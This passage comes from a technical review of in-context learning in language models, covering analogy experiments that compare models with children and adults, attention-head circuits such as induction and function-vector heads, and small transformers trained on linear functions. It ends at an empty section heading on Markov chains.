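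The two sides' measurements are compatible. GPT-4 could name the next letter when asked for it, but often could not tell how two given letters were related. A letter puzzle requires both, because the solver has to notice that n follows t and then find what follows c. Webb and colleagues count the first step as preparation for the analogy, but it could equally be part of the analogy, since the solver finds the rule in that step. On either view, GPT-4 could find many of these rules with a tool, but not reliably without one.

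In the original digit matrices, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. Counting can't explain this drop either, and GPT-4 had not simply misread the layout, since it could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its accuracy, which was 79%, but those puzzles left out every rule that depends on numerical order. Unfamiliar symbols therefore seem to cause little trouble by themselves, but more when the solver has to learn an order for them.

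### Children and unfamiliar symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave easier puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then puzzles with the same rules in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols. The strings had only two letters in the simplest cases, and the rules involved moving one or two places along the list or repeating letters. Each model took the test more than 50 times, with slightly different letters. These are the average scores, as percentages:

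| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. The children's scores did not fall, which is strong evidence that they had learned rules about order that did not depend on particular letters. Practice may have helped them, because the alphabets always came in the same order. But the models also had their earlier puzzles and answers in the prompt, and they did worse without that material.

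In further tests, the models easily carried over rules that repeat symbols, which don't require knowing the symbols' order, but had trouble with rules that move backwards or two places forwards in the symbol list. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three alphabets when asked directly, yet its analogy score fell. The models also gave literal answers, such as changing "g h" to "g c" because "a b" had become "a c". These made up 5% to 21% of each model's answers, while the adults and children gave none.

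The comparison is somewhat uneven. The children saw Greek letters, whereas the models received the letters' names, such as "alpha". The models could also write only 10 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models could not build a representation of a new alphabet as they went along, but the experiment supports this only for immediate answers.

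### What the letter puzzles leave open

None of these experiments tested the reasoning models released since late 2024, which Lewis and Mitchell explicitly left for later work. A reasoning model can number the letters in its chain of thought and check a rule before answering, so it would probably do far better on the simple puzzles than GPT-4 did. The closest later evidence is from the grid puzzles, where replacing digits with symbols hurt GPT-5.2's performance, but much less than the symbol alphabets hurt Llama's or Gemma's.

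Letter puzzles also leave out the meanings that people use in most analogies. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker and colleagues compared people and models on problems that include such meanings. They designed the problems to be hard to explain with existing theories, including Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, in which people make an analogy by matching the relations in one situation to those in another. Some models succeeded on many of the tasks, and the researchers concluded that the most advanced models may capture some aspects of human analogical reasoning. These results are a reason to study models as possible theories of human reasoning, but they don't prove that models reason as people do, because different processes could produce similar answers.

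### Learning what "wudsy" means

A person's answers while learning a rule reveal more about how they learn it than their final score does. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) therefore compares the answers of models and people throughout an experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2016. The learner sees groups of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, says which are "wudsy", a made-up word, and is told the right answers after each group. The models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", with all the earlier groups and answers in the prompt.

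Each of the 112 rules came with 25 groups containing about 75 objects in total. For 34 rules, the answer depended only on the object itself, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 required comparing the object with the rest of its group, as in "the only blue object". About 22 people had learned each rule from the same list.

The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, after the learner had seen most of the evidence, as percentages.

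| | Rules about the object itself | Rules about the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 74 |
| Gemma 7B | 97 | 78 |

GPT-4 and Gemma could clearly learn the simpler rules from examples. The group scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 71% with a shorter list. A model can get many objects right with a rough rule, or from how often the answer is yes.

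Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule as it went along. Its labels matched its stated rule about 96% of the time, so the statements seem to describe what it was doing. By the end, it had stated a rule equivalent to the true one for 44% of the simpler rules and none of the group rules. It tended to combine descriptions of earlier examples. When the true rule was "the same colour as another object", it proposed a list of large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green, which fit only 39% of the earlier labels.

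The comparison with human learning used a Bayesian rule model, which starts with logical building blocks such as "and", "or" and "not" and combines them into candidate rules. It weighs each candidate by

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first term on the right measures how plausible the rule was beforehand, which is usually higher for short rules, and the second measures how well the rule predicts the labels. For the simpler rules, the Bayesian model's best candidate was equivalent to the true rule 82% of the time, far more often than GPT-4's.

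But a model can find the right rule without learning as people do. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, then tested it on new lists of objects. Its answers accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers from object to object, significantly more than the Bayesian model's did. It often made mistakes at the same points as people, when a new example contradicted the most natural guess so far. A version fine-tuned on the correct answers was more accurate, but its answers accounted for only 58% of the variation.

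The better fit therefore reflects fine-tuning as well as in-context learning. The fine-tuned Gemma still had to infer each rule from its prompt, but training had already adjusted its weights to make its guesses more like people's. The researchers who built the Bayesian model had also fitted it to human answers, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The match was just as close on 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of the fine-tuning, though these shared logical parts with the other rules. When a rule depended on which colour was in the majority, a concept absent from the original 112 rules, fine-tuning on them barely changed the model's behaviour.

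## How pretrained models complete abstract patterns and use invented labels

With open models, researchers can study how a model gets from the examples in its prompt to its next token by recording and changing what each attention head does while the model runs. The model's answers and stated rules don't show this process. The most detailed results come from two simple tasks: completing patterns such as ABA made of arbitrary words, and classifying sentences using made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". In both, the model answers without a chain of thought.

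### Induction heads

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, they make "sat" more likely.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this to two heads in different layers. The first copies into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "sat" now also holds "comes after cat". The second head, working at the latest "cat", finds the position with that record and copies its token, "sat". The particular words don't matter, so these heads can repeat a sequence that never occurred in training. (They also form in small transformers trained on Markov chains, which the next section covers.)

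Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models, including cases where an earlier token only resembles the current one. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

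Later evidence on the role of induction heads is mixed. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of three pretrained models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. However, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes that the heads that produce function vectors drive in-context learning. Few of these are also induction heads.

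### Activation patching and function vectors

Activation patching tests whether a part of a model helps cause its answer. Researchers record the part's activity on one prompt, insert it while the model processes another prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a simple example. The clean prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and the model has to complete "clean". The corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so its demonstrations no longer show opposites. If a head's activity from the clean prompt makes the model more likely to answer "dirty" on the corrupted one, the head carries information about the task. The size of its effect is

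P(correct answer | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(correct answer | corrupted prompt)

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, measured this effect for all 448 heads of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They used tasks such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or a French translation, and picked the ten heads with the largest average effect. To compute a task's function vector, they averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts for that task and added the ten averages together.

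They then added the vector to the residual stream while the model processed a single word with no demonstrations. Over six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8% to 84% for the larger Llama 2 70B. These figures count only words that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave the antonym 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

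Adding the vector in a late layer had little effect, so the vector probably triggers computation in later layers instead of containing the answer. But GPT-J had already learned antonyms and capitals, so these results show how examples lead it to retrieve a task it has learned, and provide little evidence about how it learns a new one.

### Completing ABA and ABB

The pattern task uses random words so that such knowledge doesn't help. Suppose a prompt contains "pen road pen" and "lamp fish lamp", then ends with "coat moon". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "coat". If the examples had been "pen road road" and "lamp fish fish", the rule would be ABB and the answer "moon". Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

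Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 70B got 95% of these problems right after two demonstrations. They identified three groups of heads, which work in this order:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, turn words into variables. At the third word of each example, they attend to the earlier word that matches it and record that word's place in the example. The second "pen" now carries the information "same as the first word", or A.
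2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third word of each example, where A is stored, and predict another A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the word that fills role A in the unfinished example and copy "coat".

To show that the first two groups of heads carry roles rather than words, Yang and colleagues copied the heads' activity between prompts with different rules but the same answer. For example, "pen road pen, lamp fish lamp, coat moon" follows ABA and "road pen pen, fish lamp lamp, moon coat" follows ABB, and the right answer to both is "coat". When they copied the activity from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "moon", which is what ABB gives for "coat moon". Neither prompt has "moon" as its answer, so the activity must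 have carried the rule.

As the researchers switched off the most influential heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell close to zero. When they switched off the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost every head to get the same drop. The test used only 20 prompts, but the difference is large.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups of heads depended mostly on a word's role but kept some trace of the word itself. The symbolic induction heads were mostly not ordinary induction heads, as a head's scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.13. A head's symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with its contribution to function vectors, so the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors.

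### What more demonstrations change

Llama 3 70B needs only two demonstrations, which makes it hard to see the ability develop. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) followed the same three stages in smaller models as the number of demonstrations grew. With one demonstration, Gemma 2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, was right 17% of the time on ABA and 57% on ABB. It was right 93% of the time with four demonstrations and 99% with ten.

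The extra demonstrations mostly strengthened heads that were already active. With each increase in the number of demonstrations, at least four of Gemma's top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five, as did at least four of its top five retrieval heads. Individual heads' effects grew up to eightfold between one demonstration and ten. Llama 3.1-8B behaved similarly, but the top heads changed more in Qwen 3-4B, where only one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five throughout.

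Wessel then moved activity from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts with one or none. The table shows Gemma's accuracy, as percentages.

| Demonstrations | Change to the model's activity | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 17 | 57 |
| 1 | All three groups of heads patched | 88 | 93 |
| 1 | Symbolic induction heads patched, from a prompt with different words | 54 | 78 |
| 0 | None | 1 | 8 |
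| 0 | Symbolic induction and retrieval heads patched | 56 | 73 |
| 0 | Function vector added | 86 | 89 |
| 0 | Function vector added, symbolic induction heads off | 65 | 89 |
| 0 | Function vector added, retrieval heads off | 13 | 29 |

With no demonstrations, the prompt contains only two words and is equally consistent with both rules. Gemma completed it with the first word when the patched activity came from an ABA prompt, and with the second word when the activity came from an ABB prompt.

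Some of this improvement could come from moving the answer itself, because the longer prompt ended with the same two words. Patching only the retrieval heads, which carry words, raised ABA accuracy with no demonstrations from 1% to 18%. The third row of the table is better evidence that the rule transfers, because accuracy rose from 17% to 54% even though the two prompts shared no words. Patching random heads lowered it to 9%.

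The function vector results show that the vector supplies the rule and the retrieval heads find the word that satisfies it, so the vector is of little use without those heads. The vector fully replaced the symbolic induction heads on ABB but only partly replaced them on ABA. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. ABA accuracy was only 2% at the vector's original strength, and it fell back to 22% at 100 times that strength. The experiment shows that Gemma can complete the pattern without demonstrations when the signal is strong enough, but not that the signal normally operates at that strength.

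Some of these heads are also used in other tasks. In Gemma, the leading symbolic induction head and the leading retrieval head were the same on simple letter-string puzzles, but the symbol abstraction heads were different.

### How such heads form in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one demonstration per prompt, to see when role-based heads appear. To test whether a model used roles, they replaced the pattern for role A at the demonstration's third token with the pattern for role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the other rule.

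The answer switched almost every time in models trained with at least 500 different tokens, but only 5% of the time in a model trained with 100. The 100-token model was still accurate on new prompts, so it must have solved them some other way, probably from statistics about individual tokens. Training on ten rules instead of two, with the same 100 tokens, raised the switching rate to 95%. Models with few tokens also developed roles after much longer training.

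The difference matters when associations learned in training no longer hold. In one version, each token appeared in only one role during training, and the test reversed the roles. A model trained with 100 tokens failed, while models trained with more tokens still applied the rule. Varied training data can therefore help a model learn a rule that works for any token.

This explains only part of what happens in large models. Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but they did not develop the symbolic induction and retrieval heads that Llama uses to apply the rule, and applied it in a different way instead.

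### From "foo" and "bar" to an answer

In the pattern task, the answer is always a word that is already in the unfinished example. With invented labels, the model has to connect a new sentence to a label that appears only after other sentences. Gao and Gao (see the first section) traced this process in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

Suppose a prompt labels a sentence about an omelette "foo", a film review "bar", a sentence about pancakes "foo" and another review "bar". It ends with a sentence about a steak and an arrow, after which the model has to give the label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the main steps are:

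1. Sixteen heads in early layers detect that "foo" and "bar" have each appeared before.
2. About 20 heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class at the label after it. The position of each "foo" now holds both "foo" and "food".
3. Two heads write the class of the steak sentence at the final arrow.
4. Other heads collect the repeat signals at the arrow. The combined signal acts as a gate, which lets later heads read the labels.
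5. About 90 upper-layer heads, called readers, match the class of the steak sentence against the classes stored at the labels and copy "foo".
6. About two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push down the most recent label, here "bar".
7. Heads in the last six layers and other late components turn the result into a prediction.

Some of these steps overlap in depth. For example, the brakes work in many of the same layers as the readers.

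Gao and Gao measured most effects by the model's *margin*, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right label divided by the probability it gives the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one, and a negative margin means it gives the wrong label the higher probability.

They used the way attention works to separate the two things stored at a label, the class and the label itself. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a vector there, called the key, with a vector computed at the current position. It then copies a second vector, the value, mostly from the positions with high scores. If heads match on the class and copy the label, the class should be in the keys and the label in the values.

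Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the right answer. For eight of the most selective readers, moving in only the values from the swapped prompt lowered the margin by 2.16, while moving in only the keys raised it by 0.56. When one sentence was instead replaced with a sentence of the other class, the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 and the values hardly mattered. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference, so the answer depended on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

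### The gate and the brakes

Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example of each class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six. Part of this improvement comes from the gate, which opens when labels repeat.

The gate works because a head's attention must always add up to 100%. When a reader has nothing to copy, it puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, known as an attention sink. The share that goes to matching labels is

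share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + m + r + e^S)

Here n is the number of matching labels, m the number of other labels, L the score of a match and S the score of the sink. The other labels have a score of zero, and r covers the rest of the prompt. With two matching labels, two others, L = 2, S = 4 and a negligible r, the matching labels get 21% of the attention. If the gate lowers S to 1, they get 76%, although L is unchanged.

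The measurements fit this account. When no label repeated, one of the clearest readers put 91% of its attention on the sink. Adding the gate signal artificially while the repeat detectors were off cut this to 37% and raised the margin by 0.58. But the results differed across the three models. Qwen gave one of the demonstrated labels on only 10% of prompts without repeats, while Llama-3.2-3B did so on 67%. Switching off the repeat detectors changed the gate signal in all three models, but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

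Gao and Gao also trained a tiny transformer from scratch to see why a gate would form. The model developed one only when copying a label didn't help on training prompts without repeats. When copying always worked, it learned to match and copy without a gate.

The brake heads counter the reader heads' bias toward recent labels. Switching off 24 brake heads in Qwen nearly tripled the average margin but also made the model prefer whichever label came last. Switching off 24 random heads had a much smaller effect. The brake heads therefore make the model less confident on average, but also less dependent on the order of the examples.

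No single reader head is essential. Switching off 20 of them lowered the margin by 0.74, but switching off any one lowered it by at most 0.09. Switching off 20 random heads did not lower the margin. Boosting three reader heads did not make up for switching off the other 17.

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough for Qwen to choose the right label. They kept 189 of its 1,152 heads working normally at the final arrow and replaced the output of the others with activity from similar prompts. Qwen preferred the right label more strongly than with all its heads working normally, whereas keeping a random set of the same size didn't work. This is strong evidence about how the model reads the labels, but it doesn't test how information about the classes reaches them, because all the heads still worked normally in the rest of the prompt.

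Familiar words make the task harder when their meanings conflict with the examples. If the prompt labels animals "food" and food "animal", the examples favour one answer and the words' meanings favour the other. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, the two roughly cancelled out. The model with 8 billion weights followed the examples, with a margin of 1.05. Both models had readers, brakes and a gate, so the improvement came from a change in the strength of these parts rather than from a new part.

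### How examples combine

Function vectors also show how several demonstrations become one signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector for each example by blocking the final position's access to the others. They then tried to reconstruct the vector v for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Injecting the sum into prompts without examples also reproduced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

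The weights matter most when some examples fit more than one rule. For example, "put" becoming "put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "walk" becoming "walked" rules out copying. In one test, three of the ten examples fit only one rule. When the examples could not exchange information, those three received 32% of the attention given to examples, close to the 30% an even split would give them. When later examples could draw on earlier ones, the three examples' share rose to 61%.

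Wang and colleagues tested simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, in which one good example can reveal the rule. No single demonstration of the additive rule from Hero's Journey shows how much each trait contributes. They did not test rules of that kind, so a weighted sum may not describe how a model learns them.

A function vector also depends on the format of the prompts it is extracted from. Opiełka and colleagues compared vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across formats, meaning they had almost no direction in common.

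They also looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, even if the format differed. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In each of the four models tested, the ten best heads for concept vectors and the ten best for function vectors shared at most one head.

Function vectors and concept vectors also have different effects. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector from English antonym prompts made "sweet" much more likely. One from French prompts made French antonyms more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts did the same for an opening bracket. Concept vectors from all three formats made "sweet" more likely, but their effects were generally weaker and almost absent on prompts without demonstrations.

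The signal that most strongly drives the answer therefore combines the rule with the prompt's format. A model can still follow the same rule in another format by forming a new function vector. But a vector that triggers a task may not represent the rule in a general form.

### Is amplifying a circuit learning a rule?

Wessel argues that demonstrations provide input to a computation that already exists in the weights, instead of specifying a new one. In support of this view, Gemma can complete the ABA pattern without any demonstrations if it receives the right internal signal. Gao and Gao likewise describe in-context learning in their setting as retrieval, because they found no step that resembled fitting a rule.

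Gao and Gao also found that the circuit cannot use some classes. The models never learned to attach labels to classes such as words with a particular third letter, however many examples the prompt contained, and they had no simple internal signal for these classes at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao inserted a class signal by hand on prompts of this kind, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the circuit for using labels was available but lacked a class signal.

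But a model can use a method already in its weights to produce a new rule, as in the earlier example of fitting a line. Finding the method there therefore doesn't tell us whether the rule itself was stored, which is what matters here.

The ABA task looks more like task retrieval than task learning, because one fixed vector can largely replace the examples. Gemma apparently already had a way to complete the pattern, even though the words were new. Linking "foo" to food is task learning in Lin and Lee's sense, because the link exists only in the prompt and swapping the labels reverses the answer. The new rule is simple, though, since it connects a familiar class to an arbitrary label. Neither experiment shows a model learning a relation that it had no prior way to represent.

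The evidence also covers a narrow range of cases. Apart from Llama 3 70B, the models in the two main experiments had at most 8 billion weights. The pattern task has two rules, and most of the label experiments have two classes and at most 12 examples. When Gao and Gao fitted their attention formula on 12 examples and applied it to 18, it overestimated the matching share for more than 90% of the heads. Wessel's method finds only parts of the model that treat ABA and ABB differently, so it could miss earlier steps required for both rules.

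These circuits also describe how a model answers immediately. A model that reasons first could write out the third letter of every word, which would make a class it doesn't normally represent visible in the text. The same heads might then be able to attach labels to that class, but none of these experiments tested this.

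## Small transformers trained on linear functions and Markov chains

The circuit experiments could not establish whether a pretrained model's training data had included a similar rule. Researchers who train small transformers from scratch on generated tasks can be certain that a test task is new. They can also calculate the best possible predictions given knowledge of only the training tasks, and the best possible given knowledge of the whole family those tasks came from, then check which the trained model's predictions resemble more.

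Most of these experiments use one of two kinds of task. In one, the rule is a linear function and the prompt lists inputs with their outputs. In the other, the prompt is a sequence of symbols from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one.

### The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts

A linear task has the form

y = w·x + noise

where x is a list of input numbers and w is a hidden list of coefficients. To get w·x, multiply each coefficient by the matching input and add up the results. If w is (0, 1) and x is (3, 5), then y is 5 plus noise. The prompt contains several pairs of x and y that share the same w, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict its y.

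In the Bayesian account, which Xie and colleagues proposed for language models, a model infers which task produced the examples. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each task before any examples. Tasks that fit the examples become more probable, and the model averages their predictions:

prediction = sum over tasks of P(task | examples) × that task's prediction

What this implies for a new task depends on the prior. Researchers therefore compare trained models with two ideal predictors that have different priors. The *memorising predictor* considers only the M rules used in training, and treats them as equally likely at the start. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of those rules:

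ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of rule i's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

The *generalising predictor* considers every possible w, using the distribution from which the experimenters drew the training rules. If that is a standard Gaussian (bell curve), the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

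X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term, the formula is ordinary least squares, which finds the w with the smallest squared error. The extra term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

Suppose the rule has only one coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training rules were y = x and y = 2x. The true rule is y = 4x, and the first example is "1 gives 4". The memorising predictor gives almost all the probability to y = 2x, and its estimate of the coefficient can never exceed 2, however many examples are given. Ridge regression estimates 4/1.25, or 3.2. After 16 such examples, its estimate is 64/16.25, or about 3.9.

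The gradient-descent account is about how a transformer calculates its answer. Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the first guess is w = 0, one step of size η on n examples gives

ŵ = (η/n)(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

This method predicts the output for a new x by adding up the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches x. An attention head can calculate this kind of sum because it compares positions and copies a weighted mixture of what they hold. Suppose (1, 1) gives 1 and (1, −1) gives −1. The terms in brackets add up to (0, 2), so with η = 1 the estimate is (0, 1), which fits both examples exactly. With most inputs, one step gives only an approximation, but a deeper transformer could take more steps.

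In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for one layer of simplified attention. The formula amounts to a single step of this kind, with a learned matrix that makes the step longer in some directions than others. What full transformers do is less clear. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* cites three groups that described transformers as running gradient descent internally, and a fourth that argued for second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error and need fewer steps.

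The two accounts can both be true, since ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior and gradient steps can approximate it. They conflict only if the prior contains only the training rules, because a plain gradient step does not use a list of stored rules.

### How many training rules are enough

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared trained transformers with both predictors while varying the number of training rules. Each rule had eight coefficients drawn from a Gaussian, and each prompt had up to 16 examples with newly drawn inputs and noise.

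With up to about 64 training rules, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It was nearly optimal on the training rules but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training rules, it began to beat the memorising predictor on new rules, and with more still, it came close to ridge regression. This is surprising because the transformer was trained to minimise error on the training rules, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on those. The transformer could learn new rules only because it did not fully minimise that error.

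Raventós and colleagues located the change more precisely by varying the amount of data for each rule. More data made the model more like the memorising predictor when there were up to 16,384 rules, and more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. In a smaller model with four layers, the threshold was about 2,900 rules. Adding layers or widening the model raised the threshold, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered it. This suggests that a model generalises partly because it can't easily store every rule.

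The test rules were new, but they came from the same Gaussian as the training rules, so they fell in the region that training had covered. This experiment therefore does not show what happens when training leaves out a whole region of rules.

### Rules from outside the training range

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* tested this by restricting the direction of w. Every w had ten coefficients and a length of 1, so it was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training rules came only from a cap around one point, the pole. The researchers measured each cap by its half-angle, the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90-degree cap covers half the sphere and a 180-degree cap covers all of it. They trained 12 models on caps from 15 to 180 degrees and tested each on rules at many distances from the pole.

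Models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and badly outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere, even nearly opposite the pole. When the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

A 120-degree cap covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the successful models had trained on most directions. However, the threshold stayed near 120 degrees when the researchers changed the number of dimensions, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the sphere covered. The threshold was also the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

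A two-dimensional example shows why a narrow cap can cause trouble. Suppose all training directions lie within 30 degrees of (1, 0), and the true w is (0, 1). The prompt contains the earlier examples, in which (1, 1) gives 1 and (1, −1) gives −1. Least squares solves w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = −1 to get w = (0, 1), and so correctly predicts 1 for the new input (0, 1).

An estimator confined to the cap can't choose (0, 1). The closest direction in the cap is about (0.87, 0.5), at the edge, 30 degrees from (1, 0), so the estimator predicts 0.5 for the same input. More examples would not help, because no direction in the cap fits them.

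A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap has this limitation. The transformers were less limited. Those trained on caps of 45 degrees or more generalised partly to rules outside the cap, although a 45-degree cap covers less than 1% of the sphere in ten dimensions. So even some of the specialised models were doing more than picking the nearest rule from the training range.

Specialising also has an advantage when there are few examples. Models trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees then had lower error inside the cap than least squares. Least squares needs ten noiseless examples to determine ten coefficients, whereas a model trained on a narrow cap has already learned roughly where w lies. Models trained on caps above the threshold performed much like least squares.

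In a further experiment, the researchers trained 480 models, varying the number of rules from 4 to 2,048 and the width of the cap the rules came from. Models trained on too few rules for the width of their cap did badly even on new rules inside it. Those trained on many rules from a narrow cap learned new rules only inside that cap. Models needed both many rules and a wide cap to succeed everywhere.

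Similar thresholds appeared in other families of functions. The threshold was about 135 degrees for a yes-or-no classification task and 60 or 135 degrees for small nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers sampled the coefficients. But in earlier studies that the paper discusses, transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the test rules were at right angles to the training rules.

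### What theory predicts about task shift

Kwon and colleagues explain the failure on rules at right angles by analysing their one-layer model after training on rules from several limited sets of directions. Suppose some training rules use only the first of three inputs and others use only the second. Adding multiples of these rules gives their *span*, which contains every rule that uses only the first two inputs, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). With long enough prompts, the model predicts any rule in the span as well as the noise allows, even though no training rule combined the two inputs. It fails on (0, 0, 1) because it never had to use the third input in training.

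If the test rules are tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the average squared error in a very long prompt is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions in the span. At 0 degrees only the noise remains. At 90 degrees the model does no better than if it always predicted zero, however many examples it sees. A six-layer transformer behaved in the same way in their experiments.

This theory does not explain the 120-degree threshold, because even a narrow cap spans the whole space. In the two-dimensional example, (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) are both in the cap, and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 1). The theory therefore gives no reason for a model trained on a narrow cap to fail outside it. One likely reason for the difference is that the one-layer model can learn only how far to step in each direction, while a deeper transformer can also learn to favour the cap itself.

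A training distribution can also cover every rule but make some of them very rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied this case for an ideal Bayesian predictor. The main term in their limit on its error is proportional to

log(1/π(w)) / T

where π(w) is the density of the training distribution at the true rule and T is the number of examples. A rule that was rarer in training therefore takes more examples to learn.

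The shape of the distribution makes a large difference for extreme rules. For one coefficient with a Gaussian distribution and a variance of 1, log(1/π(w)) is 2.9 at w = 2 and 50.9 at w = 10. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common, and it gives 3.7 at w = 2 and 9.7 at w = 10. The Gaussian is slightly better for the ordinary rule (w = 2), but it requires about five times as many examples to get the same limit for the extreme rule (w = 10).

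Transformers trained on linear functions followed this pattern when they had an unlimited supply of training rules. Training on Gaussian rules worked best when the test rules moved a little from the centre, and training on heavy-tailed rules worked best when they moved far. With few training rules, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Azizian and Hasan also prove a limit on how much training on too few rules can hurt performance, and this limit gets worse as the tails get heavier. Intuitively, a small sample contains too few extreme rules to learn from.

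In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a more general upper limit on the error, which adds a term for the distance between the training and test distributions of tasks. Models can have errors well below this limit, as those trained on wide caps do.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

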